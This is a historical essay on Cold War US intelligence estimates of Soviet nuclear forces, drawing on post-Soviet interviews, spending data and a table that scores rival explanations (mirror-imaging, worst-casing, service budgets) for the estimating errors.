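Even a successful attack on the silos would have left the United States with its missile submarines and many of its bombers. In the NIE for 1980, the estimators judged that these, along with the ICBMs that survived, could destroy more than 70 percent of the Soviet economy by value. Critics of the SALT II treaty did not dispute that the United States could retaliate. They argued that it would not dare to:

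1. The Soviets destroy most of the American ICBMs with a fraction of their own.
2. The United States has then lost the only weapons with which it could destroy Soviet silos. It can still destroy Soviet cities.
3. If it does so, the Soviets use their remaining missiles to destroy American cities.
4. The president therefore gives in.
5. Because both governments can foresee this, the Soviets never have to attack. They can simply take more risks in a crisis and expect the United States to back down.

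On this view, the danger would last until the mid-to-late 1980s, when the United States would field accurate new missiles of its own, especially the land-based MX.

The fourth step is the weakest. An attack on every silo would have exploded about 2,100 half-megaton warheads on American soil, a total of roughly 1,000 megatons. The fallout would probably have killed millions. Soviet leaders would have had to bet their country's existence that a president would see this as a limited attack and hold back. They would also have had to bet that he would not empty the silos by launching the Minuteman missiles before the Soviet warheads arrived.

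In 1983 President Reagan appointed a commission on strategic forces under Brent Scowcroft, a retired general who had been President Ford's national security adviser. It concluded that a disarming Soviet attack was virtually impossible, even though it was still using the older, more alarming accuracy figures, which were corrected the following year. Garthoff notes that estimators had made the same point ten years before the commission, on the grounds that the United States had built submarines, bombers and ICBMs so that it would not depend on any one of them.

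The different forces also protected each other through timing. Soviet ICBMs would take about half an hour to reach the American silos, which gave bombers on alert time to take off. Submarines close to the coast could strike the bomber bases sooner, but those explosions would warn the United States before the ICBMs arrived, so Soviet planners could not easily surprise both the bombers and the missile silos.

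Someone who feared coercion could accept all of this. The fifth step requires only that Soviet leaders feel bolder and American leaders more cautious, which the commission could not disprove by showing that an attack would fail. The agencies disagreed about this in the 1980 estimate, although Garthoff thinks they differed more in tone than substance. The DIA and the military services held that Soviet leaders were confident the balance had shifted in their favor, and that their foreign policy would become more aggressive as their advantage grew. Stansfield Turner, the DCI, wrote that the relationship between the strategic balance and Soviet behavior was "uncertain." He too expected the Soviets to probe and challenge the United States in the early to mid-1980s, but thought a Soviet attack on the United States or Western Europe highly unlikely.

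Earlier crises gave some support to both sides. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet Union backed down when it was much weaker in nuclear weapons, as the theory of coercion predicts. But Khrushchev had put heavy pressure on the West over Berlin in 1961, when he had four ICBM launchers. If Soviet leaders took such risks when they were weak, it is hard to say how much more risk they would have taken with a better chance of destroying silos.

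By exaggerating Soviet missile accuracy, American estimates could have created some of the vulnerability to coercion that they were meant to warn against. Soviet planners knew how accurate their missiles were, so the estimates should not have made them bolder, but an American president who believed the estimates might still have given way in a crisis.

The alarm helped justify the MX and the Trident II submarine missile, and eventually the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile defense program. The Scowcroft Commission recommended putting the MX in existing Minuteman silos, and the Air Force deployed 50 there starting in 1986. If those silos had been as vulnerable as the 1978 estimates implied, they would have been a poor place for the country's most valuable new missile.

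## What Soviet sources later showed about intentions and military spending

Around 1990, as the Soviet Union was collapsing, some of the officials who had planned its nuclear forces began to talk to American researchers. John Hines, a former U.S. Army officer who had analyzed Soviet strategy in Washington, interviewed them in Moscow for a study the Pentagon commissioned from the BDM Corporation, a contractor. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) contains interviews with 22 Soviet and seven American officials. The study stayed out of public view until the National Security Archive released it in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009).

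The Soviet group included Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, who headed the General Staff from 1984 to 1988, and General Andrian Danilevich, who directed the writing of the General Staff's main work on strategy in the 1970s. It also included Iurii Mozzhorin, who had run the leading missile research institute for 30 years, and Vitalii Kataev, whose papers were the source of Podvig's accuracy figures.

### First strikes, deterrence and victory

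Nearly all the Soviet officials said they had believed the United States was preparing to strike first. None described a Soviet decision to strike first. Danilevich acknowledged that some Soviet plans and exercises included a first strike on the United States, but he said the political leaders never discussed launching one.

In the 1960s, Defense Minister Andrei Grechko and other commanders did want to be able to preempt, meaning to strike an enemy who was about to attack. They doubted that much of their force could retaliate after an American attack. Aleksei Kalashnikov, a missile-testing official, calculated that communications were so fragile that only 2 percent of Soviet missiles would launch in retaliation. The rocket forces' institute estimated 10 percent. For a force of 1,400 ICBMs, that is 28 or 140 missiles. According to Burr and Savranskaya, preemption remained an option until Brezhnev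 renounced it in 1980.

By then Soviet planners had put more effort into surviving an attack or launching while one was under way. The BDM researchers thought American officials had come to underrate the chance of Soviet preemption. This mistake was reassuring but dangerous, because American moves in a crisis could have provoked the attack they were meant to prevent.

The officials also said they had accepted deterrence by the late 1960s, though not in its American form. General Vladimir Dvorkin, who directed the rocket forces' institute, described it as "not allowing" the United States to believe that it could attack without suffering a devastating reply, or to feel secure enough to impose its will in Europe. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines 1995), a doctoral thesis based on the same interviews, reports Danilevich as saying that the Soviet Union never considered its own vulnerability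 desirable. Soviet leaders tolerated mutual assured destruction because they could not escape it, so Team B was right that they had not adopted it as a goal.

Soviet sources give much less support to Team B's claim that the Soviets thought they could win a nuclear war. In 1968 a Defense Ministry study found that the Soviet Union could not win even if it struck first. In 1972 military planners showed Brezhnev the results of a simulated American attack that killed 80 million Soviet citizens and destroyed 85 percent of industry. They then asked him to press a button to launch a practice retaliation. By Danilevich's account, Brezhnev turned pale, his hand trembled, and he asked Grechko several times whether this was really an exercise. Danilevich said the political leaders never took part in another nuclear exercise and left nuclear strategy to the General Staff.

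Soviet officers meanwhile kept publishing articles about victory. Pipes argued that Soviet military publications always reflected the official position because censorship was so strict. He was right, but the censorship also made them a poor guide to what well-informed officials believed. Hines lists as "suppressed" several internal studies from the late 1960s and early 1970s which found that nuclear war would have no victors or that using nuclear weapons would be counterproductive. Readers of the journals would have seen the doctrine but not these studies.

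### How far to trust the interviews

The officials had reasons to describe their old plans as defensive. They had lost the Cold War, they were talking to an American, and several were defending their life's work. Hines could not check most of their answers against documents, because the Soviet archives were almost entirely closed for the years after 1963. He returned to the best-informed officials over three or four years and tried to question people separately, but he could not always keep them apart. Kataev sat in on the interview with General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the rocket forces, and answered some of the questions himself. The printed record of that interview is a summary that a colleague of Hines prepared from notes.

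Some of the answers were wrong or contradictory. Korobushin said in 1992 that all Soviet land-based missiles were protected against blast pressures of more than 1,400 psi. The documents that Podvig used show that even in 1985 only 31 percent of Soviet silos met roughly that standard. The witnesses also disagreed about whether the Soviet Union had deployed "Dead Hand," a system that would launch missiles automatically if an attack killed the leadership. Korobushin said it existed and could be switched on in a crisis. Danilevich said the Soviets had judged automatic triggers too dangerous and stopped developing them. A third official said the military had rejected the system on Korobushin's advice.

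One would expect former insiders to answer these factual questions about equipment reliably. Their recollections of what Brezhnev or Grechko privately intended deserve at least as much caution. Hines also counted his surprise at some answers as validation, which is a weak test because a false answer can be surprising too.

The testimony is more persuasive where it went against the speaker's interest. Several officials admitted that the Soviet Union had sought nuclear superiority, which they had no reason to do if they wanted to seem peaceful. Vitalii Tsygichko, a military analyst, said the political leaders tried to get ahead after reaching parity in the early 1970s and did not officially accept parity until after 1985. Danilevich agreed that the Soviet Union had sought superiority, "just as the U.S." had.

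The American hawks were right that the Soviet Union sought superiority, and Garthoff, who had written that its leadership disavowed superiority, was apparently wrong. But Soviet officials wanted a lead mainly for security, which for them included keeping their influence in Europe and elsewhere, and not for the reason Team B gave. They thought the nuclear balance was always shifting and that a country that did not try to lead would soon fall behind. They did not feel safe even when they had more ICBMs than the United States.

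### Who wanted all the missiles

Many of the interviewed officials said that the defense industry often decided what weapons to build. They rejected American analysts' general assumption that Soviet weapons reflected what commanders had asked for. That assumption had made it natural to ask what the commanders meant to do with thousands of accurate warheads.

Hines traces industry's power to Brezhnev, who had come up through the defense industry and avoided decisions that would anger any of its leaders. Eight to ten ministries built weapons, each with the same formal rank as the Defense Ministry. At one point the Soviet Union was developing 12 ICBMs. Factories kept making obsolete tanks alongside better ones because closing a production line would have disrupted the plan. When some officials proposed cutting the number of missiles, industrial managers objected that it would cause unemployment.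 In 1976 Brezhnev made Dmitrii Ustinov, the most powerful of the industrialists, Minister of Defense. General Makhmut Gareev recalled that the armed forces felt they "had been taken over by the enemy."

A general has a motive to blame industry for the excesses of the arms race, but Hines says that the industrialists told him much the same. Andrew Marshall, who headed the Pentagon office that commissioned the study, was still not persuaded that the industrialists had determined the size of the missile force. His doubt is reasonable, because Brezhnev could have overruled them, as Khrushchev had when he canceled whole classes of weapons, but chose not to. The industrialists could also use the desire for superiority to argue for more orders. The interviews cannot show how much that desire and the pressure from industry each contributed to the size of the force.

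The documents support the industrial explanation for at least one important decision. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, Soviet officials argued so bitterly over the next generation of ICBMs that they called the dispute the "small civil war." They eventually approved three missiles with MIRVs, the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19. Podvig concludes that they did this largely to satisfy the competing design bureaus and to hold down the cost of converting silos. Hitting a particular set of American targets would hardly have required all three.

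The plan that came out of this argument also set a ceiling of 6,200 to 6,500 ICBM warheads, to be reached by the early 1980s and kept at about that level for the rest of the decade. American analysts saw the number rising by about 500 a year, mistook the fixed program for open-ended growth, and extended the trend. In 1981–82 they predicted about 10,000 warheads by 1988, assuming that the Soviets would not observe SALT II.

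Podvig also uses the missiles' design as evidence of their purpose. Soviet engineers built the new ICBMs to launch within about three minutes of a nuclear attack on their silos, tested electronics against radiation in underground explosions, and spent two decades trying to make mobile missiles work. These programs are only moderate evidence for a retaliatory strategy, because an attacker would also want his remaining missiles to survive. The Soviets' decision to shelve a guided warhead in 1980 is better evidence. The warhead would have been far more accurate against American silos and the most useful of these projects for a first strike, yet they shelved it at the height of American alarm. They revived it in 1984 but never deployed it.

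Garthoff had faulted American estimators for ignoring Soviet reactions to American programs. The interviews support him on technology but much less on the number of missiles. The Soviets developed MIRVs in response to the American ones, and they built the Buran space shuttle because they wrongly believed that the American shuttle was a military system. But Hines concludes that they would probably have kept building missiles in large numbers even if the United States had shown restraint. If so, American overestimates contributed less to the Soviet buildup than critics of worst-case estimates supposed.

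### A heavier burden that was growing more slowly

Soviet military spending offered another way to judge what the leaders wanted. The published defense budget was useless, so CIA analysts estimated spending from the forces they could observe. They counted the troops, missiles, tanks and ships, estimated what each cost in rubles, and added up the results. The burden on the economy was then:

share of GNP = (quantity of forces × ruble cost of each item) / GNP

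In 1976 the CIA raised its estimate of the share of Soviet GNP spent on defense from 6–8 percent to 11–13 percent. The increase came overwhelmingly from higher estimates of what Soviet weapons cost. New evidence on Soviet prices, including the 1970 budget figure that Team B also cited, showed that Soviet factories were much less efficient at making weapons than analysts had believed.

In 1982 and 1983 CIA analysts also revised their estimate of how fast Soviet defense spending was growing. They had been reporting 4 to 5 percent a year. They now found that it had grown by only about 2 percent a year since 1976, and that spending on new weapons had hardly grown at all.

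The two corrections sound contradictory, since one made the Soviet effort look larger and the other made it look smaller. But the first was about the level of spending and the second was about its growth. Suppose that Soviet forces in 1976 amount to 100 units, which analysts first thought cost one unit of money each and then decided cost two:

| | Quantity | Cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
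| 1976, old costs | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 1976, corrected costs | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| 1983, if growth is 4.5% a year | 136 | 2 | 272 |
| 1983, if growth is 2% a year | 115 | 2 | 230 |

With both corrections, spending in 1983 is 15 percent below what the faster growth rate would have produced, but still far above the 136 that analysts would have calculated from the old costs and the faster growth. Spending could remain a high share of GNP even as its growth slowed, because economic growth was slowing too.

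Each side in the American debate could use one of these findings. The first supported Team B's view that Soviet leaders would sacrifice a great deal for military power, and in his memoirs Mikhail Gorbachev put the burden even higher, at about 20 percent. But a heavy burden was poor evidence of Soviet strength, because a country that has to spend twice as much for the same tank is less able to win an arms race.

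The second finding is hard to reconcile with Team B's picture of a Soviet leadership rushing toward usable superiority in the early 1980s. One would expect such a government to speed up its weapons purchases. Steady output fits better with factory managers who wanted to keep their production lines running and with the warhead ceiling in Kataev's papers. However, industrial bottlenecks and a failing economy could also have held purchases down against the leaders' wishes.

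Soviet military spending was flat but high, so it still bought a great many weapons. According to the figures Podvig found, the Soviets put 278 improved SS-18s and 330 improved SS-19s into service between 1979 and 1983. Both sides could therefore cite accurate evidence, since new missiles arrived every year but spending did not accelerate.

### Plans for Europe and a secret weapons program

The best evidence for the hawks concerns Europe. Soviet planners assumed that NATO would start a war there, but they meant to fight it by attacking. By the mid-1980s, Hines reports, the General Staff thought that Warsaw Pact armies might reach the English Channel quickly without setting off a large nuclear war in Europe. They would start by striking NATO's airfields with conventional weapons and send fast armored groups deep behind its lines. The SS-20 missiles would deter NATO from using nuclear weapons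 to stop them.

This comes close to Team B's claim that the purpose of nuclear superiority was to let the Soviets exploit their larger conventional forces. General Gelii Batenin, who had worked for Akhromeev, even implied that the SS-20 increased some officers' appetite for war. This evidence also makes Soviet promises not to use nuclear weapons first less impressive, since a side that expects to win a conventional war gives up little by making them. Korobushin told Hines that the Soviets "would have crushed NATO forces in a conventional conflict," leaving NATO to use nuclear weapons first.

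In the early 1980s, Hines tried to persuade American officials that the Soviets did not regard nuclear weapons as an ordinary tool and were working hard on ways to fight without them. Some of them confused planning to win a war with deciding to start one, and took him to mean that the Soviets were preparing to start a conventional war, which he did not believe.

The biological weapons program is stronger evidence of bad faith. In 1975 the Soviet Union ratified the treaty banning such weapons while secretly expanding its program through a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth about the leak, but they learned how large the program was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected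 to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had existed.

Those who had warned that the Soviets would cheat on a treaty and conceal an entire class of weapons were right, but that does not strengthen Team B's suspicion about submarine detectors. A system for tracking submarines across the oceans would have been much harder to hide than a biological weapons plant, which can look much like a vaccine factory.

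### The Soviet search for signs of an attack

Soviet officials also made worst-case estimates, often from the same kinds of evidence. Satellite photographs showed them that American missile silos stood close together, and they thought the silos were poorly protected. They reasoned that a country expecting to retaliate would protect its missiles better, so these must be meant for a first strike. But most Soviet silos could withstand less blast than Podvig assumes Minuteman silos could, so the Soviets seem to have drawn an alarming conclusion from a weakness that was worse in their own silos. Team B, by contrast, had taken well-protected Soviet bunkers as a sign of aggressive plans.

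Asked why he had feared an imminent American attack in the early 1980s, Korobushin cited the deployment of "more Minuteman missiles," MIRVs and flying command posts. But the United States had stopped adding Minuteman missiles in the 1960s and had begun deploying MIRVs in 1970. Newer developments gave the Soviets better grounds for worry. A 1980 presidential directive on nuclear targeting, PD-59, suggested that American missiles might strike the Soviet leadership early in a war. In late 1983 the United States began deploying Pershing II missiles in West Germany, from where they could reach Soviet targets within minutes.

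Hines and colleagues record Kataev's view that the Pershing II could have been aimed only at the leadership in Moscow, because it could not reach most Soviet missiles. The United States gave its range as about 1,800 kilometers, too short to reach Moscow from its bases, while Soviet officials put it at about 2,500. As with the Backfire, the two sides disagreed over a few hundred kilometers of range that determined whether the weapon was regional or could threaten the other side's capital.

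In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told his officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence began a worldwide search for warning signs. They called the operation RYaN, after the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later made public some of the instructions. Officers were to watch for lights burning late in government offices, unusual movements of senior officials and drives to collect more blood.

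Almost every item on the list was far more likely to have an innocent cause, such as a ministry working late on a budget, than to signal preparations for war. The officers in the field also had little reason to report that they had found nothing. According to Gordievsky, many of them did not believe that an attack was coming but sent alarming details because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow then treated the reports as confirmation. Soviet leaders remembered that Stalin had ignored warnings before Germany's surprise attack in June 1941, which helps explain why they thought missing a real signal would be worse than collecting false ones.

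Kataev recalled that his department of the Central Committee regarded these years as "a pre-wartime period" and kept someone on duty every night. How close this fear came to causing a war is still disputed. In November 1983 NATO practiced the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and the Soviets put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. American intelligence concluded in a May 1984 estimate that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict, and it attributed much of their alarm to propaganda. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which had proposed Team B, reviewed the episode and criticized that estimate as too confident. The board thought at least some Soviet leaders had probably been sincerely afraid.

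## Mirror-imaging and worst-casing as explanations of the errors

Worst-casing and mirror-imaging are two of the usual explanations for the American errors. Worst-casing means reporting the most dangerous possibility instead of the most likely one. American analysts who forecast 800 Soviet bombers could claim to be erring on the safe side in this way, as could KGB officers who reported lit windows in London. Mirror-imaging means assuming that Soviet leaders thought as Americans did. The two should produce different patterns of error, but critics often make both charges against the same estimate.

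### What errors to expect

An analyst who worst-cases adds a margin to his best estimate:

estimate = most likely value + safety margin

An analyst who assumes the worst has more room to inflate his estimate when he knows less. If the evidence allows anything from 10 to 500 missile launchers, he can choose a number near 500, but if he can count the launchers in a photograph, he can hardly add any. His errors should therefore be on the high side and shrink as the evidence improves.

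An analyst who mirror-images fills the gaps in his evidence with American behavior:

estimate = w × (what the evidence shows) + (1 − w) × (what Americans would do)

Here w is the weight the estimator gives to the evidence, from 0 to 1. If the evidence is accurate, his error is (1 − w) × (American choice − Soviet choice). His estimate will be too high where Americans would have built more of a weapon than the Soviets chose to build, and too low where Americans would have built less. No estimator worked from such formulas, but they help show the direction of each error.

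Better evidence reduces errors from both mirror-imaging and worst-casing, so a shrinking error does not show which habit caused it. An underestimate is more informative, because the safety margin added in worst-casing cannot produce one.

### Where the two ideas came from

Intelligence agencies practiced worst-casing before anyone theorized about it. In November 1950, during the Korean War, an NIE warned of a "grave danger" of war with the Soviet Union and predicted that Soviet strength relative to the West would peak in about 1952. A month later, another NIE said the agencies could not disregard the possibility that Moscow had already decided on general war. According to Garthoff, it was January 1952 before they cautiously judged a deliberate Soviet attack unlikely.

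An NIE used similar wording in February 1989, two months after Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would withdraw 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe. It said the agencies could not "rule out" that the Warsaw Pact might start a war after only partial mobilization if it saw a chance of decisive results. Garthoff calls this probably one of the most bizarre estimates of the Cold War. A statement that war cannot be ruled out is almost always true, and it gives the reader no idea how likely war is.

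The critique of mirror-imaging took shape in the late 1960s at RAND, a research organization that worked largely for the Air Force. The historian Kyle Balzer traces it in The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022). James Schlesinger, the future Secretary of Defense, dismissed as "half-baked" the idea that the Soviets would answer each American weapons program with a well-chosen program of their own. He thought budgets and entrenched bureaucracies made Soviet responses slow and often poor. Graham Allison, then a doctoral student working with RAND, gave the example of the early Soviet weakness in nuclear forces, which he attributed to the Ground Forces. They dominated the military, controlled the missiles until 1960, and had little interest in striking another continent.

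### The hawks' version and Garthoff's

In 1976 Team B called mirror-imaging, especially the assumption that Soviet leaders shared American ideas of deterrence, perhaps the gravest cause of the NIEs' mistakes about Soviet aims. It also accused the estimators of thinking in opposites that made sense only to Americans, such as war and peace or offense and defense, when Soviet leaders saw each pair as parts of a single strategy. In 2025 the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP) reprinted parts of the report with an introduction claiming that some of the faults the report identified still distort American assessments of adversaries.

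If the hawks were right about mirror-imaging, the NIEs should have been too low, because American analysts who thought a modest deterrent was enough would expect the Soviets to stop building early. In Garthoff's version, the analysts assumed that Soviet planners shared America's interest in intercontinental weapons, so the NIEs should have been too high for those weapons and too low for weapons meant for use in Europe and Asia.

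Garthoff writes that critics of mirror-imaging have not recognized his example. This is a little unfair, because Team B included "strategic vs. peripheral" in its list of false opposites. Stephen Rosen, a Harvard political scientist who defended Team B when Garthoff presented his paper, also cited the same errors about medium-range bombers and missiles. Both versions of the mirror-imaging criticism can be true, since an analyst might wrongly assume both that the Soviets wanted only a deterrent and that they wanted the American kind.

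The hawks' version of the mirror-imaging explanation best fits the ICBM forecasts of the 1960s, although in those forecasts the analysts attributed American theory, not American practice, to the Soviets. A critic who already knows the outcome can therefore choose whichever of the two explains the error. This makes mirror-imaging too flexible to test unless the critic can show how the analysts reasoned.

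The special estimate of November 1961, which the CIA has since published, shows some of the reasoning. The estimators thought Soviet leaders wanted military power for several reasons besides deterring an attack, such as adding weight to their political demands and demonstrating the success of their cause. But when they judged that several hundred ICBMs would be enough, they considered only deterrence and retaliation and allowed no missiles for the other motives.

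### The forces that could not reach America

Garthoff's best evidence is that the same NIEs were wrong in opposite directions. When the Badger began entering Soviet units in 1954, the estimators expected the number of jet medium bombers to level off at about 700 by 1958. By 1960 the Soviets had more than twice as many. The estimators also underestimated how many the Soviets would keep when the force later shrank.

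They repeated the mistake with medium- and intermediate-range missiles. As late as October 1963 they attributed the Soviet interest in these weapons to "an apparent lag" in strategic thinking rather than to different Soviet priorities.

The bomber forecasts in this table date from March 1956, and the missile forecasts from February 1960:

| Force | Forecast | Actual | Forecast as a share of actual |
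|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers | 700 by mid-1959 | at most 150, plus 50 tankers | 350–470% |
| Jet medium bombers | about 700 by 1958 | over 1,400 by 1960 | under 50% |
| ICBM launchers | 350–450 by mid-1963 | 91 | 385–495% |
| Medium- and intermediate-range launchers | 250 by mid-1961 | 709 at the peak | 35% |

The estimates of total forces were much more accurate than the estimates of their parts. The estimators expected about 1,400 bombers of the two kinds combined, and the Soviets built up to somewhat more than 1,550. They expected 600 to 700 missile launchers, and by mid-1963 the Soviets had roughly 700. So they had a fair idea of how much the Soviets would build but were badly wrong about its purpose. If they had simply been adding safety margins, the totals should have been too high as well.

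A defender of the worst-case explanation could answer that the worst case for an American was an attack on the United States. Soviet factories could build only so many aircraft, so an analyst who assumed more heavy bombers might have had to assume fewer medium ones. This is plausible for the bombers but less so for the missiles. The estimators presented 250 launchers as the number the Soviets needed, not the number they could still build after making ICBMs. America's allies and many of its own bases were within range of these missiles, so a cautious analyst had good reason to estimate high.

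Missing information explains little here, by Garthoff's account, although the estimators clearly lacked some evidence about the size of the missile program in 1960.

The medium bombers also count against part of Balzer's argument in The Strategy Bridge. He thinks analysts projected American industrial capacity onto the Soviet Union, and that they should have learned from the missing heavy bombers how little Soviet industry could produce. But Soviet factories built more than 1,400 jet medium bombers in these years. Capacity may have mattered somewhat, since heavy bombers are larger and harder to build, but the Soviets evidently preferred medium bombers.

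Some of the ICBMs that the estimators failed to predict in the 1960s were regional weapons too. By the early 1970s the Soviets had deployed about 310 SS-11s, which had intercontinental range, mainly against targets in Europe and Asia. The highest forecast made in 1965 for mid-1975 was 1,000 ICBM launchers, about 600 too few, and these SS-11s make up roughly half of the shortfall. They explain much less of the error in the forecasts for 1970, when only 80 of the 1,371 launchers had this role.

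### When an American standard supplied the worst case

Mirror-imaging and worst-casing often occurred together. In estimating Soviet heavy bombers, analysts inferred from American experience what the Soviets would want to build and assumed that they would build it quickly. Balzer cites the historian Lawrence Freedman's finding that analysts often used the American analogue to resolve ambiguous evidence.

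The SA-5, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile, is a clearer example. According to The Strategy Bridge, the Soviet Union spent more on air defenses than on strategic offensive forces from 1945 to the early 1960s. American estimators judged these defenses mainly against the Strategic Air Command, the American long-range bomber force, and found them inadequate. They could not understand why the Soviets kept paying for them. But Soviet planners also had to worry about the air forces of NATO and other countries around their borders.

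The SA-5 could reach high altitudes, which seemed pointless given how the Strategic Air Command planned to attack. Some estimators, especially in the Air Force and the Defense Department, therefore speculated, wrongly, that it must be able to shoot down ballistic missiles. The SA-5's altitude puzzled them because they considered only American bombers, and they chose the most threatening explanation for it.

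The high estimates of the Backfire's range had a similar origin, since their assumptions about fuel and aerodynamics suited an American bomber of that size better than a Soviet one. A good American design thus served as the upper limit for a Soviet one. General Keegan was also worst-casing when, according to The Space Review, he inferred what the Soviets would do with the bomber from what it could do in some circumstances.

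Some errors could have come from either mirror-imaging or worst-casing. In 1972 the estimators expected a new Soviet heavy bomber to enter service in 1978, but the first few arrived in 1988. In 1975 they expected the Soviets to replace 94 percent of their old heavy bombers by 1985. The Soviets replaced none, apart from some newer Bears that amounted to about 15 percent of the force. The United States was then developing the B-1 to replace the B-52, so analysts may have expected the Soviets to do the same, but worst-case assumptions alone could have led to the same forecast.

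### Missing information

The errors in the later estimates were mostly overestimates, whereas a lack of information alone should have produced about as many underestimates. Garthoff reports that between 1974 and 1986 the NIEs overestimated the initial deployment of 10 out of 17 new or modernized Soviet weapons and underestimated only one. If each of those 11 errors had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of at least ten overestimates would have been about 1 in 170. The true chance was higher because the errors were not independent, since the same people made many of them under the same assumptions, but the pattern still suggests a bias.

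The slow response to Gorbachev is even harder to blame on a lack of evidence, because the agencies had much of the evidence but set a high standard for accepting good news. In November 1987 an NIE predicted that even the most radical Soviet reformers would not accept an inferior military position. In June 1988 CIA analysts wrote that there was a good chance of unilateral Soviet defense cuts by the end of the decade. Yet on 1 December the annual estimate of strategic forces found no "sufficiently compelling" evidence of a fundamental change in the Soviet approach to war and called it prudent to wait and see. Less than a week later, Gorbachev announced that he would cut his armed forces by 500,000 men.

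### Service budgets

An agency has an institutional interest in an estimate if it stands to gain or lose from the estimate, whether or not the estimate is true. If the armed services' interest in buying weapons determined their estimates, each service's errors should have favored its own budget.

The ICBM forecasts of 1960–61 fit the services' budget interests well. The Air Force's forecast was the highest, and those of the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, were the lowest. The Navy also stood to gain from high estimates of the Soviet fleet, and the estimates of the mid-1950s overstated the growth in Soviet submarines and aircraft carriers.

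The services also fought over who should compare Soviet and American forces. In the NIE completed in March 1980, Stansfield Turner used measures of what the two sides' forces could accomplish against each other, which made the Soviet forces look less capable. The DIA and the armed services objected that only the Defense Department should make such comparisons. The next estimate appeared with two complete sets of key judgments. Turner answered that letting the department control every comparison involving its own forces was not in the national interest. He had a good point, though the services could reasonably reply that they knew more about American forces than the CIA did.

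Other cases count against the budget explanation. During the Korean War, the Army undercounted Soviet soldiers by more than a million. The Air Force, which supplied most of the figures on Soviet aircraft, underestimated the number of medium bombers. Those bombers did little to justify buying B-52s, but undercounting them did not help the Air Force either. During the missile gap, the State Department's intelligence bureau was nearly as alarmed as the Air Force, although it did not buy missiles. The CIA's estimates were also much too high.

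Team B made the opposite charge. Some of its members thought civilian analysts toned down the military agencies' warnings out of bureaucratic rivalry. Garthoff replies that if the analysts did so, it was to the CIA's credit. His reply shows how easily each side could excuse a bias it liked.

Institutional interest explains the agencies' disagreements better than their shared errors. The unconscious slanting that Betts described may partly explain those errors. A career bomber pilot may sincerely think that any sensible government would want bombers. In that case, budget interests and mirror-imaging lead to the same estimate without any cynicism.

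### Correcting the last mistake

Analysts who have just been wrong in public may lean too far the other way. If such overcorrection were the main cause, the errors should have alternated between overestimates and underestimates, but the first two big errors were both overestimates. In late 1957, the agencies forecast 500 Soviet ICBMs as they were giving up their forecast of 800 bombers.

The explanation fits the 1970s better. Garthoff thinks the low missile forecasts of the 1960s contributed to what he calls a second missile-gap alarm. Analysts can also revise an estimate that was not wrong, as the agencies apparently did with Soviet missile accuracy after the outside panel criticized them in 1976.

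### Scoring the cases

In this table, "yes" means that an explanation fits the direction of the error and there is some evidence the analysts reasoned that way. "Partly" means that it fits the direction but the evidence is weak, or that it explains only part of the error. "No" means that it does not fit, or that there is no good evidence for it.

| Case | Error | Worst-casing | Mirror-imaging | Missing information | Service budgets | Last mistake |
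|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet troops, early 1950s | Too low | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Heavy bombers and tankers, 1954–57 | Too high | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Medium bombers, 1954–57 | Too low | No | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| ICBMs, 1957–61 | Too high | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Medium-range missiles, 1960–62 | Too low | No | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| ICBMs, 1963–69 | Too low | No | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
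| Missile defenses, late 1960s | Too high | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| SS-9 as a MIRV, 1969 (military agencies) | Too high | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Cost of Soviet weapons, before 1976 | Too low | No | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Backfire range, 1976 (Air Force) | Too high | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Team B's forecasts, 1976 | Too high | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
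| Missile accuracy, 1977–83 | Too high | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| New weapons and warheads, 1974–86 | Too high | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Response to Gorbachev, 1986–89 | Threat too high | Yes | No | No | Partly | No |

Many of these scores are arguable, and the rows overlap, so column totals would mean little. The five underestimates are the most useful rows, and worst-casing explains none of them. Mirror-imaging explains the underestimates of medium bombers, medium-range missiles and 1960s ICBMs, while a lack of information is enough to explain the error in the troop count and most of the error about costs.

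Worst-casing explains the overestimates better, but it is easy to claim after the fact, because any overestimate looks as if analysts had added a margin to it. The best direct evidence of a margin is the June 1961 estimate of 50 to 100 ICBM launchers, well above the minimum of 8 to 24 that the analysts could support.

### Making the diagnosis in advance

Mirror-imaging was much easier to recognize in 1995 than in 1960. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Robert Jervis starts from the fact that a government must form an image of another's intentions in order to act, and that this image may be wrong. He thought governments tend to see others as more hostile, centralized and coordinated than they are. What Soviet officials later said about the power of the defense industry fits his point about centralization and coordination. His point about hostility does not fit the ICBM forecasts of the 1960s,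 so an analyst who routinely discounted signs of Soviet ambition would have made those forecasts worse.

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, wrote articles for the agency's analysts between 1978 and 1986 that applied psychological research to intelligence work. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer 1999) collects them. In the chapter *Keeping an Open Mind*, he describes a mind-set as a summary of everything an analyst thinks he knows about a subject. A mind-set is, in his view, unavoidable and resists change once formed. He warns against assuming that foreign leaders will act as Americans would, but concedes that analysts may have to do so when they do not know how those leaders think. His colleague Jack Davis adds in the introduction that knowing about such biases does little by itself to help an analyst avoid them.

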